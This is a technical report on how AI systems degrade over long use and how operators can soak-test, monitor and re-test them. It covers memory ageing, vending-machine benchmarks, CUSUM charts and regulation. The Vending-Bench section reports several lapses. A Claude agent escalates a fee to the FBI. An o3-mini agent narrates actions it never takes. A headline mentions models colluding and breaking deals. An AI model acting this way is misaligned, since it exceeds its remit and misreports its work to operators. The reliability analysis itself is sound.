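Suppose two agents each complete 100-step tasks 90.5 percent of the time. Agent A has a constant failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per step. Agent B's failure rate follows a Weibull curve with k = 2, so it rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken. The share of runs that get through n steps without a failure is

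Agent A: S(n) = exp(−n/1,000)

Agent B: S(n) = exp[−(n/316)²]

| Steps | Agent A's runs without a failure | Agent B's runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 300 | 74.1% | 40.7% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.005% |

Agent B looks like the better of the two on tasks of fewer than 100 steps, but it almost never succeeds on tasks of 1,000 steps.

An agent could end up like Agent B by building on its own mistakes. Suppose one step in ten leaves a small error in its files, and each error has a 1 in 5,000 chance of ruining the task at every later step. After 50 steps there are about five errors, and the chance of failure is 0.1 percent per step, the same as Agent A's. After 1,000 steps there are about a hundred errors, and the chance is 2 percent per step. An agent that regularly checked and repaired its files could keep the number of errors, and therefore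 its failure rate, roughly level.

Testers can distinguish the two agents with less testing overall if they make each run longer. They would need about 950 runs of each agent at 50 steps, but only about 30 at 300 steps, according to the sample-size formula for testing changes. Testers who already have results from 100-step tasks can look at when the failures happened. About 51 percent of Agent A's failures come in the first 50 steps, compared with 26 percent of Agent B's.

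### How an agent's memory ages

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and their answers can get worse as the notes accumulate. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for measuring this decline, and distinguishes four mechanisms of ageing.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The system drops details when it writes or rewrites its memory | Share of facts missing from memory at the end |
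| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory |
| Revision | A fact changes, but the agent gives another version | Share of changed facts answered with the wrong version |
| Maintenance | An operation on the system, such as replacing the model that writes the memory, removes stored facts | Extra facts lost compared with a run without the operation |

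A program generates the test histories by inserting invented facts into ordinary conversations. In one history, the user mentions their library membership number, 46912, in an early session, and an uncle's and a cousin's numbers come up in later sessions. At set checkpoints, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and ask for the user's number. The right answers are known because the program inserted the facts, so a fixed rule can grade the agent's replies.

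The main experiments used histories of 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. All the basic facts were stated in the first eight sessions, and there were ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems with GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, though not in every combination. They ran most combinations on 18 histories. A stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, answered 99 percent of the questions correctly when it could read the whole history, so the questions were rarely the cause of wrong answers.

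The table below shows how often agents recalled basic facts at session 50, with the change since session 8 in percentage points.

| Type of memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 8% (−85) | 94% (−6) | 97% (0) |
| Search over all past exchanges | 58% (−37) | 62% (−37) | 69% (−29) |
| Notebook that the model edits | 19% (−29) | 87% (−3) | 92% (−5) |
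| Latest session plus a summary of older ones | 7% (−45) | 2% (−47) | 8% (−83) |

At session 8, GPT-4o mini was 93 percent accurate when it read the whole history and 95 percent accurate when it searched the history. By session 50, searching was seven times as accurate as reading everything. A developer who chose between the two methods after eight sessions would have seen no sign of the later gap.

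A better model solved the problem only for some kinds of memory. GPT-6 Luna was far better than GPT-4o mini at keeping a notebook, but it lost as much accuracy as GPT-4o mini when using search, because the search often missed the right exchange among many similar ones. These losses are hard to notice after release because GPT-4o mini rarely said that it didn't know, and increasingly gave another person's number instead.

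The summaries did badly with every model in the table, but the researchers had limited them to about 2 percent of the history's length, and a higher limit might have helped. Some of the loss also had little to do with ageing. With GPT-6 Luna, accuracy was already down to 49 percent at session 8, so a fairly short test would have been enough to reject this design.

Facts that changed caused other errors. At session 50, MemoryOS, which keeps old versions of facts, gave the wrong version of a changed fact 87 percent of the time with GPT-4o mini and 85 percent with GPT-6 Luna. For SimpleMem, where the model itself writes the memory, the error rate was 43 percent with GPT-4o mini and 9 percent with GPT-6 Luna. Questions about a fact's history were harder still. With a full 200-session history in its prompt, GPT-6 Luna correctly counted the versions of a fact 92 percent of the time when there were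 six, but only 6 percent of the time when there were 30. That result comes from only 12 histories, but the drop is too large to be noise.

To study maintenance, Zhu and colleagues replaced the memory-writing model at session 30 and compared the result with an otherwise identical run. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a summary from the older Haiku 4.5, the system lost an extra 64 percent of the facts it had held at session 8. Systems that kept every exchange lost almost nothing. In the report's terms, the replacement is a faulty change to the system, but a release test on a newly installed agent couldn't detect the failure because a new agent has no stored facts to lose. Catching it requires regression tests that include old memories.

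### Finding the part that has aged

To find which part of an old agent needs repair when it answers wrongly, Zhu and colleagues ask it the same questions under three conditions. They first let the agent work normally and measure its accuracy, A₁. They then replace its search with a perfect one that returns every relevant item in its memory, and measure A₂. Finally, they give it the relevant passages of the original conversations and measure A₃. In the last two conditions the agent also receives the competing facts, so it still has to choose between them.

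Search error = A₂ − A₁

Writing error = A₃ − A₂

Use error = 1 − A₃

If an agent scores 60, 85 and 98 percent, 25 points of its 40-point loss come from searching, 13 from what it wrote down, and 2 from how it used the evidence. The researchers caution that these results show where a repair is likely needed but don't prove the exact cause.

In one history, the user's budgeting app works with ZephyrBank and a friend's app works with StarlingBank. At session 50, six of seven memory systems gave StarlingBank as the bank that the user's app worked with. Perfect search corrected three of them. The other three had not stored the link between ZephyrBank and the user's app, so better search couldn't correct their answers.

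Two further cases show that a model can lose a stored fact with or without warning. In a summary written by GPT-6 Luna, a line about the user's favourite cosmetics brand moved towards the end as the text grew. Between sessions 30 and 35 the summary exceeded its word limit, and the software cut off the end, including that line. An operator could have predicted this loss from the length of the summary. GPT-4o mini lost the same fact from its notebook without any such warning, when a single update after session 24 deleted 86 notes and left 5.

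AgingBench may make agents look more reliable than they are, because its questions specify exactly which fact is needed. When agents had to complete a task instead, such as writing an email to "my gym", their accuracy fell, and most of the failed drafts still looked complete. AgingBench also uses artificial conversations and has not yet tested whether these mechanisms build up in the same way over weeks of real use.

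### Agents left to run a business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well language models could run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But the model's worst run sold nothing, and on average its sales stopped after 102 simulated days, about four fifths of the way through the run.

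The usual cause was a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have tried again later, but one Claude agent declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. An agent running on o3-mini began describing its actions instead of carrying them out, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

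These models are old, but the experiment shows a problem in interpreting long runs. Nearly every agent eventually stopped selling, but that could happen even if the failure rate didn't rise with age. If every order has the same 5 percent chance of starting a permanent breakdown, 40 percent of agents will have broken down after 10 orders and 64 percent after 20. To identify wear-out, testers have to count breakdowns per order among the agents still working at each age.

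Backlund and Petersson doubted that full memory was to blame, since the day a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day its sales stopped (0.17 across nine models). However, this result depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped after 25 days although its memory took 111 days to fill. Without that model, the correlation in their published figures is about 0.81. They also point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. This is evidence against the growing length of the text causing the breakdown, but old messages were dropping out of the memory during those days, and losing them may have done some harm.

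Later versions of Vending-Bench last longer. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Tests this long are still unusual. A slide by Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), gives 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and at most 175 for the other benchmarks listed.

Vending-Bench 2 scores agents by their bank balance at the end of the year, and Andon Labs estimates that a skilled person could reach about $63,000. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competition between agents in summer 2026, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A final balance can't show whether an agent did well until October and then collapsed, or earned too little all year. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, therefore also tracks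 how performance changes over time.

Records from real businesses have a different weakness. A Claude agent has run vending machines for Anthropic in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare as the project went on. But staff kept changing the agent's tools and set-up, so the improvement doesn't show how an unchanged agent would have performed over the same period.

### Long conversations

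A conversation is also stored state, because the model receives the earlier messages each time it writes a reply. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The statement gives no figures for how often this happened or after how many messages.

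OpenAI has since estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards in difficult conversations about mental health by 65 percent. In later work on risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI reported that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of danger to others. This work uses summaries of safety-related context, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The summaries may help the model remember an early warning sign, but because they are stored, a mistake in one could affect later replies.

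These percentages are averages, and an average can improve while failures still become more frequent as a conversation grows. Comparing real conversations of different lengths wouldn't show whether length itself causes failures, because people in serious distress may write for longer, and their conversations may be harder from the first message.

A better test puts the same final message after 5, 50 and 500 earlier ones and compares the replies. Testers should try several kinds of earlier conversation, since 500 messages about recipes may have less effect than 500 in which the user gradually becomes more desperate. The deployment simulations described earlier can supply realistic cases, but testers would need to oversample the longest conversations and report the failure rate for each range of lengths. But an older model wrote the earlier replies in these cases, and the new model's replies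 might have led the conversation elsewhere.

### Chips that compute wrongly

A worn or damaged chip can keep running but return a wrong number for certain calculations, perhaps only when it is hot, and the software then continues with that number. Engineers call this silent data corruption. A failing chip affects only the requests that pass through it, whereas the compiler bug at Anthropic affected any server that ran the same software under the same conditions.

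Suppose an operator has 2,000 chips, and one of them starts to corrupt one in 1,000 of its replies. If the chips share the work equally, the overall failure rate rises by one in two million, which no test of answer quality will detect. The operator can instead run calculations with known answers on every chip and check the results. By the rule of three, running 3,000 calculations on each chip gives a 95 percent chance of catching one that gets one in 1,000 wrong.

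The test calculations should resemble the model's own, because a chip may fail only on particular operations. They have to run in a fixed order, since adding the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different results even on a healthy chip. A chip that passes before release can still develop a fault as it ages, so the operator has to repeat the check for as long as the chips are in use.

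### How to run a soak test

Engineers should base a soak test on how people use the system. Army officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for 8 hours at a time, but the battery at Dhahran ran for over 100 hours. For an AI system, engineers can check the records of an earlier version for the longest time between restarts, the longest conversation and the largest memory file.

1. Set the length to the longest period between resets, with a margin. If the hospital empties the triage assistant's memory file every ten weeks but sometimes forgets, the test might cover 15 weeks of corrections.
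2. Use realistic work, including quiet periods, interrupted tasks and software updates. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning appeared only after an hour without activity.
3. Record everything that might accumulate, such as memory use, response times and the number of notes, and plot each against age.
4. At set ages, copy the system's state and give the same tasks to the aged copy and a fresh one. Discard the copies afterwards, so that the test itself doesn't add to the state.
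5. If the aged copy does worse, reset its parts one at a time until the difference disappears.

A change by the supplier or harder tasks would affect both the aged copy and the fresh one, so a gap between them suggests that the aged copy's state is the cause. A fresh copy can't answer questions about past sessions, so testers should give it the relevant facts, as Zhu and colleagues did in their third condition.

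One run isn't enough if failures depend partly on chance. By the rule of three, it takes 30 month-long runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one agent in ten fails within a month. The runs can be done in parallel, so the test takes a month, but the operator pays for 30 months of use.

### Speeding up the ageing

Testers can shorten a soak test by starting the system in the state it would reach after long use. This works best when they know exactly what changes with use. The Patriot's error depended on the number in its clock, so testers who suspected the clock could have set it to 100 hours, simulated a Scud and seen the failure within minutes.

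Testers can also compress the work into less time. A program can send ten weeks of corrections to the triage assistant in an afternoon, and the memory file will reach its limit after the same number of corrections as it would in normal use. This method will miss failures that depend on calendar time, such as one caused by a password that expires after 30 days.

AgingBench compresses long use into fewer sessions, which can distort the result. Its 50-session histories contain as much competing material as the researchers would expect in 200 sessions. That is a reasonable way to test interference, which depends on how many similar facts the memory holds. But a system that rewrites its summary after every session does so 50 times instead of 200, so it has fewer chances to lose a fact, and the test could understate ageing. The test could also overstate ageing, because each rewrite has to deal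 with more competing material at once, which might cause losses that wouldn't happen at the normal pace.

Testers can check an accelerated test by running a few copies at normal speed. If the triage assistant's errors start to rise after 350 corrections at both speeds, the rise probably depends on the number of corrections. If they start to rise after only 200 corrections at normal speed, the accelerated test has left something out. Perhaps nurses contradict one another's corrections, while the test used corrections that all agreed. The slow copies may still be running when the system goes into service, but because they started earlier, they can reveal failures before users encounter them.

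### Is "wear-out" a fair name?

One could object that only the chip failures are wear-out. A worn turbine blade has lost metal, whereas the Patriot's program was the same after 100 hours as when its engineers wrote it. Its mistake was therefore also a latent defect, triggered by a long running time. On this view, engineers should correct the program, and calling the failure wear-out makes a design error sound like an unavoidable effect of use.

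The objection is right about the cause. A second Patriot computer switched on at the same moment would have had the same clock error. Two copies of an AI system with the same leak and the same workload will also fail at about the same time, so operators should restart them at different times.

"Wear-out" is still a useful description for planning tests. The chance of failure rises with use, so a short test underestimates it, and operators can prevent failures by acting before the system reaches a certain age. The term also covers damage that can be reversed. A restart fixes a memory leak, but it can't recover the 86 notes that GPT-4o mini deleted, and clearing a notebook to remove bad notes also deletes the good ones. Testers should therefore try the planned reset on an aged system and check both what it repairs and what it removes.

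Regular restarts can also hide a fault until conditions change. The leaking triage software crashes after 8,000 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, a weekly restart prevents the crash, so the leak can go unnoticed indefinitely. If use grows to 1,200 requests a day, the software will crash on the seventh day, a few hours before the restart.

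## Monitoring and re-testing for each class of failure

After these tests, an operator still has to decide what to measure in service, how often, and what to do when the figures get worse. Airlines faced the same decision with aircraft parts and found that different kinds of failure need different checks.

### The logic of maintenance

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) lists four basic tasks that mechanics can schedule: inspecting a part for signs of approaching failure, overhauling it before a set age, discarding it before a set age, and looking for failures the crew has not noticed.

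Overhauling or replacing a part on a schedule helps only if its failure rate rises with age. Emptying the triage assistant's memory file every nine weeks prevents a wear-out failure, but reinstalling the same weights every month achieves nothing. Retraining can counter gradual decay by replacing old data with new, but the changed version needs its own regression tests.

Periodic inspection works for failures that develop slowly, if there is a measurable sign and enough time to act on it. The triage assistant's memory file grows by 100 words a day and reaches its limit after 70 days. It is 80 percent full on day 56, two weeks before the limit. A weekly check will catch this in time, but a monthly check could miss the two-week period entirely. A sensible rule is to check at least twice within the expected warning time.

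Some failures give no warning, so neither renewal nor inspection will prevent them. For these, the operator needs a fallback or a design that limits the harm. Nowlan and Heap call for redesigning an item if no maintenance task can reduce a safety risk to an acceptable level. The triage assistant's rule that gives urgent priority to anyone with a very fast pulse is a redesign of this kind.

Checking for unnoticed failures matters most for the monitoring itself, because without a test, no one notices a broken alarm until they need it. Suppose an alarm breaks once a year on average and the operator tests it monthly. Each break then goes undetected for about half a month, so the alarm is out of action about 4 percent of the time. With a yearly test, it would be out of action over a third of the time. In Bajaj's collection of incidents, the median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure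 failures and 720 hours for failures of the evaluation system, though each group had only a handful of cases.

### What an operator can measure

Suppose an online shop's AI customer-service agent handles 10,000 conversations a day. It answers questions about deliveries and returns, and can issue small refunds. It gets something wrong in 2 percent of conversations. The shop has several ways to find out if that rate rises.

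The most direct way to monitor a shop's AI agent is to compare its answers with what later happened, such as whether a parcel arrived on the promised day. However, outcomes can take a long time to become known. If they take 30 days, and the shop needs 19 days' worth of outcomes to recognise a rise in wrong answers, the detection delay (the time between the start of a failure and the operator learning of it) is 49 days.

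A model can also change the outcomes used to judge it. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the useful alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Counting only untreated patients avoids this problem, but the model gave most of them low risk scores, so the result may be a poor measure of its accuracy for other patients.

Graded samples arrive sooner. Staff, or another AI model, grade a random selection of conversations each day. Grading mistakes make a change in the failure rate harder to detect. If graders catch 90 percent of failures and wrongly flag 1 percent of good conversations, a true rise from 2 to 3 percent appears as a rise from 2.78 to 3.67 percent. Detecting it takes about 6,200 graded conversations per period, compared with 3,800 for perfect graders. If the grader is an AI model, an update to it can also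 look like a change in the agent. The shop can check for this by having the grader regrade the same set of old conversations every month.

The shop can also send the agent fixed test questions at regular intervals, by the same route as customers' messages. Because the questions never change, a sudden drop in the score points to a change in the system. A run every four hours has only an even chance of falling within a two-hour fault, so the interval should depend on how short a fault the shop wants to catch. The fixed questions don't show whether customers have started asking about other things. Their answer key can also go out of date, and an agent that gives the old answers will still get full marks.

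Input statistics, such as the length and topics of messages, are available immediately and need no grading, but they cause many false alarms. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 records in each group, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, even if the change has no effect on accuracy.

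In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce such alarms by testing only the inputs a model relies on most. Their models predicted failures of computing jobs and hard disks. Retraining only after an alarm performed similarly to retraining every period, and required about 30,000 fewer labelled records for the jobs and 260,000 fewer for the disks. This saves time for the experts who label the records. The method still cannot detect changes that don't show up in the inputs.

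User reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Bajaj describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, although the airline had no such policy. A tribunal held the airline liable. A customer can't report a mistake like this until the company refuses the claim, and many customers never report one, so complaints are a poor measure of the failure rate.

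### Why input statistics miss concept drift

Suppose customers ask the shop's agent 1,000 questions in a week, and 100 of those questions are whether they can return an item after 20 days. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the agent correctly says yes. Overall, it answers 950 of the 1,000 correctly. The following Monday, the shop shortens the period to 14 days, but nobody updates the agent. Customers ask the same 1,000 questions that week and get the same replies.

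| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about returns after 20 days | 100 | 100 |
| Other questions | 900 | 900 |
| Replies of "yes" to the returns question | 100 | 100 |
| Correct replies overall | 950 | 850 |

Any statistic calculated from the questions has the same value in both weeks. In the notation used earlier, P(x) is unchanged and only P(y|x) has changed. The agent's replies are the same too, so monitoring its outputs doesn't help. In practice, customers might ask more about returns after a policy change, and the shop might notice, but an increase in questions doesn't show whether the answers are wrong.

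One way to estimate accuracy without labels is to take the accuracy measured earlier for each type of question and recalculate the average for the new mix, as in the triage example with older patients. This assumes that accuracy within each type hasn't changed and that no new types have appeared.

Another method averages the model's own confidence. If a model is 98 percent confident in 600 answers and 80 percent confident in 400, its estimated accuracy is

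0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 80 = 90.8 percent

This works if answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, and if that remains true as the data change. But the shop's agent would be just as confident about the 30-day return period after the shop abolished it.

Several models can also check one another. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) presents an "Ensemble Monitoring Model" that assesses how uncertain an AI model is when it detects brain bleeds, so that doctors know when to be careful. Disagreement between models is a useful warning that a scan is difficult, but agreement is reassuring only if the models don't make the same mistakes. For example, several models trained on the old returns policy would agree on the wrong answer.

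Any estimate of accuracy from inputs and replies alone depends on assumptions, because the same inputs and replies are compatible with both 95 and 85 percent accuracy. Someone has to check at least some of the answers to find out which figure is right.

### How long it takes to notice

Suppose the shop grades 200 conversations a day and compares one period with the next. The sample-size formula for testing changes gives the number it needs in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent:

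n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

At 200 a day, that takes 19 days. If the rate rises halfway through one 19-day period, the shop may not recognise the change until the end of the next period, about four weeks after the rise.

The table below gives the time needed for other increases from 2 percent and the number of extra failures customers would experience while the shop collects a full period of data.

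| New failure rate | Graded conversations per period | Days at 200 a day | Additional failures in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 69 | 3,400 |
| 3% | 3,800 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 6 | 1,100 |
| 6% | 370 | 2 | 740 |

If a rise in the failure rate is half as large, it harms half as many customers each day but takes roughly four times as long to detect. A small rise can therefore affect more customers than a large one before anyone notices.

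Grading more conversations shortens the delay in catching a rise in failures. If each conversation takes three minutes, grading 200 a day takes ten hours of staff time, and grading 400 takes twenty. An operator with a fixed budget has to decide which rises it needs to catch quickly and which it can tolerate for longer.

### Adding up small increases

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, usually detects a lasting rise sooner because it updates a running total every day. If x_t is the number of failures in day t's sample, the total is

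S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The total starts at zero, and the operator raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k lies between the normal number of failures and the number that should cause concern. At a 2 percent failure rate, a sample of 200 contains 4 failures on average, and at 3 percent it contains 6, so the shop sets k at 5. The total tends to fall by 1 a day at the normal rate and rise by 1 a day at the higher rate. Because the total can't go below zero, a long run of good days doesn't delay the response to a later rise in failures.

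Here is how the total might develop over eight days with h set at 10.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 200 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

No single day's count is proof of a problem, because even nine or more failures in a day would occur by chance about once in 50 days at the normal rate. The alarm comes on day 8 because most days that week were slightly worse than usual.

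SAS's *XCHART Statement* gives the same rule with each value measured in standard deviations from the normal level. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k at half the shift the user wants to detect quickly, which matches the shop's choice of a value midway between 4 and 6. ISO's standard *Control charts* (2021) covers CUSUM procedures for measurements and counts.

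With these settings, the shop would detect a rise to 3 percent in about ten days on average and get a false alarm roughly once every 20 months. Lowering h to 8 would shorten detection by about two days but give a false alarm about every eight months. Part of the improvement over the 19-day comparison comes from assuming the normal rate is known. If the true normal rate were 2.25 percent, the same chart would give a false alarm every three or four months, so the shop should measure its baseline carefully first.

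Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tested a CUSUM on an AI model that looks for breast cancer in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026). For an abrupt shift of 1.5 standard deviations, it raised an alarm after an average of five days, with about 293 days between false alarms. The shop's shift is only about one standard deviation, so it takes longer to detect. They also show that the method can work without true diagnoses, for example by tracking how often the model returns a negative result. Such a chart can't detect concept drift that leaves the model's results unchanged.

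The operator must choose h before seeing the data, and should base it on how many false alarms staff can investigate. Prathapan, a fellow at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a tool that calculates the settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and then estimates the detection delay. If the shop kept a separate chart for each of ten topics, and each chart gave a false alarm every 20 months, it would have to investigate one about every two months.

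### Matching the check to the failure

The table below lists the signals to monitor and the approach to re-testing for each class of failure. Opponents who adapt their attacks have their own row because they look for defects that ordinary users rarely encounter.

| Failure class | Signal | Interval | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent defect | User reports and graded samples | Daily | One confirmed serious failure, or a new error that recurs | Block the harmful action and add a test case |
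| Faulty change | Fixed test questions | After every known change, and hourly for unannounced ones | More failures than chance would explain | Return to the previous version |
| Outside shock | Input statistics and staff workload | Hourly | Conditions near the limit found in the stress test | Use the fallback |
| Adapting opponents | Audits of cases that the system approved | Daily | The same trick succeeds more than once | Close the gap and repeat the attack tests |
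| Gradual decay | True outcomes or graded samples | Daily sample, with a full re-test before the estimated shelf life ends | CUSUM above its threshold | Retrain or update, then run the regression suite |
| Wear-out | Size or age of stored state | At least twice within the warning time | A margin below the age at which the soak test found failures | Restart, clear or restore the state |

When an alarm doesn't identify the class of failure, comparing several signals can narrow it down. If the agent does worse on both customers' questions and the fixed test questions, something in the system has probably changed. If only the graded customer conversations have got worse, the shop should check whether customers are asking different questions. If they aren't, the right answers may have changed or the agent's stored notes may have deteriorated. The shop can tell which by giving the same tasks to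 a fresh copy of the agent, as in a soak test.

Models should be re-tested both on a schedule and after changes. A schedule works for gradual decay, because the shelf-life estimate gives a date for the next test. But a test due in March comes too late if the supplier replaces the model in January, so a new model, prompt, tool or policy should also trigger a test.

### What monitoring teams lack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied the difficulties of monitoring in 2025 and published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The study drew on 87 papers and three workshops, held from April to May 2025, with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The report gives total attendance as over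 250, but the separate counts add up to 216.

Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. Human interaction came up more among workshop participants than in the papers, which the researchers think may mean that it is relatively underexplored.

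Several of the reported problems directly affect the plans described here. Participants lacked good labelled data for checking performance, and asked how to set baselines and decide how far a system may deviate from them before someone acts. They struggled to detect drift and to follow performance over long periods. Logs were scattered across systems, and monitoring was expensive, especially when it required people. One participant expected only unhappy customers to answer automatic feedback requests. Participants also didn't agree on how often to monitor or who should be responsible.

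These findings describe what experts found difficult, and can't show how common each difficulty is or which monitoring method works best. The researchers took notes at the workshops instead of recording them, and the literature search ended in June 2025. NIST AI 800-4 doesn't set intervals or alarm thresholds. The participants' repeated requests for guidance suggest that many organisations had to work these out themselves at the time.

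### A tolerance for wrong answers

UK financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the most disruption they can accept. Firms usually think of this as a length of outage. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that they should also set tolerances for incorrect results, because an AI system can keep responding on time while its answers get worse. In his example, a credit model scores every application promptly but becomes less accurate as the firm moves into a new group of customers, and monitoring designed for outages would miss the decline.

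The shop could decide to tolerate a failure rate of 3 percent for up to 14 days and a rate of 10 percent for at most one day. Its CUSUM would normally detect a rise to 10 percent on the first day, since a sample of 200 would contain about 20 failures and bring the running total to 15. Detecting a rise to 3 percent would take ten days on average and sometimes more than 14, and staff would still need time to find the cause. The shop would therefore have to grade more conversations or accept a longer limit.

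Bajaj proposes limits by type of use: 1 failure per 1,000 requests for critical decisions, 5 for customer service and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three, a medium-severity one as one and a low-severity one as half. These numbers are one researcher's proposal. If the shop's failures were of medium severity, its normal rate of 20 per 1,000 would already be four times the customer service limit.

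Shelby also says that a fallback needs staff who can still do the work and who practise it regularly. Human oversight is a routine answer to the risk of AI failure, he notes, but it isn't a workable fallback if the firm has closed down the manual process that the AI system replaced. In his example, a customer-service assistant has a workable fallback as long as the firm keeps a contact centre that could take over. If the assistant works well for a year, managers may be tempted to shrink the centre, and the firm would then lose its fallback without having decided to remove it.

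The proposal hasn't been tested in practice. Shelby acknowledges that a firm may be unable to inspect a model bought from an outside supplier, and that the supplier may change it without notice. The firm can still grade the model's answers and repeat fixed questions, but if the answers get worse, it may not be able to find out why.

### Legal duties

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a plan for monitoring those systems after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. A separate article requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary customer service.

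The EU's Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the AI Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Shelby points out that the UK's and EU's resilience rules for financial firms already apply, so those firms can't wait for the later dates.

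In the United States, the makers of AI-enabled medical devices can submit a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance (2024, reissued in August 2025), the agency reviews this plan with the application to market the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The plan should describe the proposed changes, how the maker will test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a triage model could include yearly retraining and the test that each new version must pass.

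Such a plan is optional, and the guidance isn't legally binding. The guidance deals mainly with planned changes, so a maker also needs monitoring to detect when an unchanged device is getting worse. The FDA has asked for comments on how to assess AI devices in real use, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

### A complete plan for a customer-service agent

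The shop's agent uses a model from an outside supplier, the shop's policy documents and stored notes about each customer. It can refund up to €50. It passes uncertain cases to a contact centre that can handle 1,500 conversations a day and normally receives 800.

The shop defines a failure as a reply that contradicts its policies or order records, or an action the customer isn't entitled to. A failure is serious if it reveals another customer's data, sends money to the wrong person or gives dangerous advice about a product.

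Before release, the shop replays 3,800 recent conversations with the agent, and staff find failures in 76 of the new replies. The baseline failure rate is therefore 2 percent, plus or minus about 0.45 points. That margin is wide enough to affect the false-alarm rate, so the shop adds the first month of graded conversations to the baseline if they show no sign of a rise in failures.

Testers then make 3,000 attempts to get refunds on other people's orders, and all fail. By the rule of three, attempts of this kind succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time, but real fraudsters may find better ones. So the shop also programs its payment software to reject any refund above €50 and any second refund on the same order, whatever the agent requests. Testers check these limits separately.

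To test for gradual decay, the shop runs the agent with policy documents that are one, two and three months old. The failure rate rises by 0.3 points per month of age, so it would pass 3 percent after a little over three months. The shop will therefore review the documents monthly. In a soak test, errors increase once the agent has more than 40 notes about a customer, so the software will remove the least useful notes when there are 30. Testers check that the software keeps the facts customers would otherwise have to repeat.

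In a stress test that simulates a postal strike, the agent hands over 25 percent of conversations. That would send 2,500 a day to a contact centre that can take 1,500. The shop prepares a call-back queue and a recorded message about delays, then repeats the test to see whether they reduce the number enough.

The agent goes first to a small share of customers, in a canary release. The shop then monitors it as follows.

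| Expected failure | Signal and interval | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious wrong action | Customer reports, which staff read hourly | One confirmed case | Disable that function |
| Faulty update by the shop or supplier | 50 fixed questions every hour | 5 or more failures in one run | Return to the previous version |
| More ordinary mistakes | 200 graded conversations a day | CUSUM above 10, with k = 5 | Find the cause, then correct and re-test |
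| Outdated policy answers | Questions on each new policy before it takes effect, and a monthly document review | Any outdated answer | Correct the documents |
| Postal strike or other shock | Number of handovers, hourly | On course for 1,200 in a day | Start the message and call-back queue |
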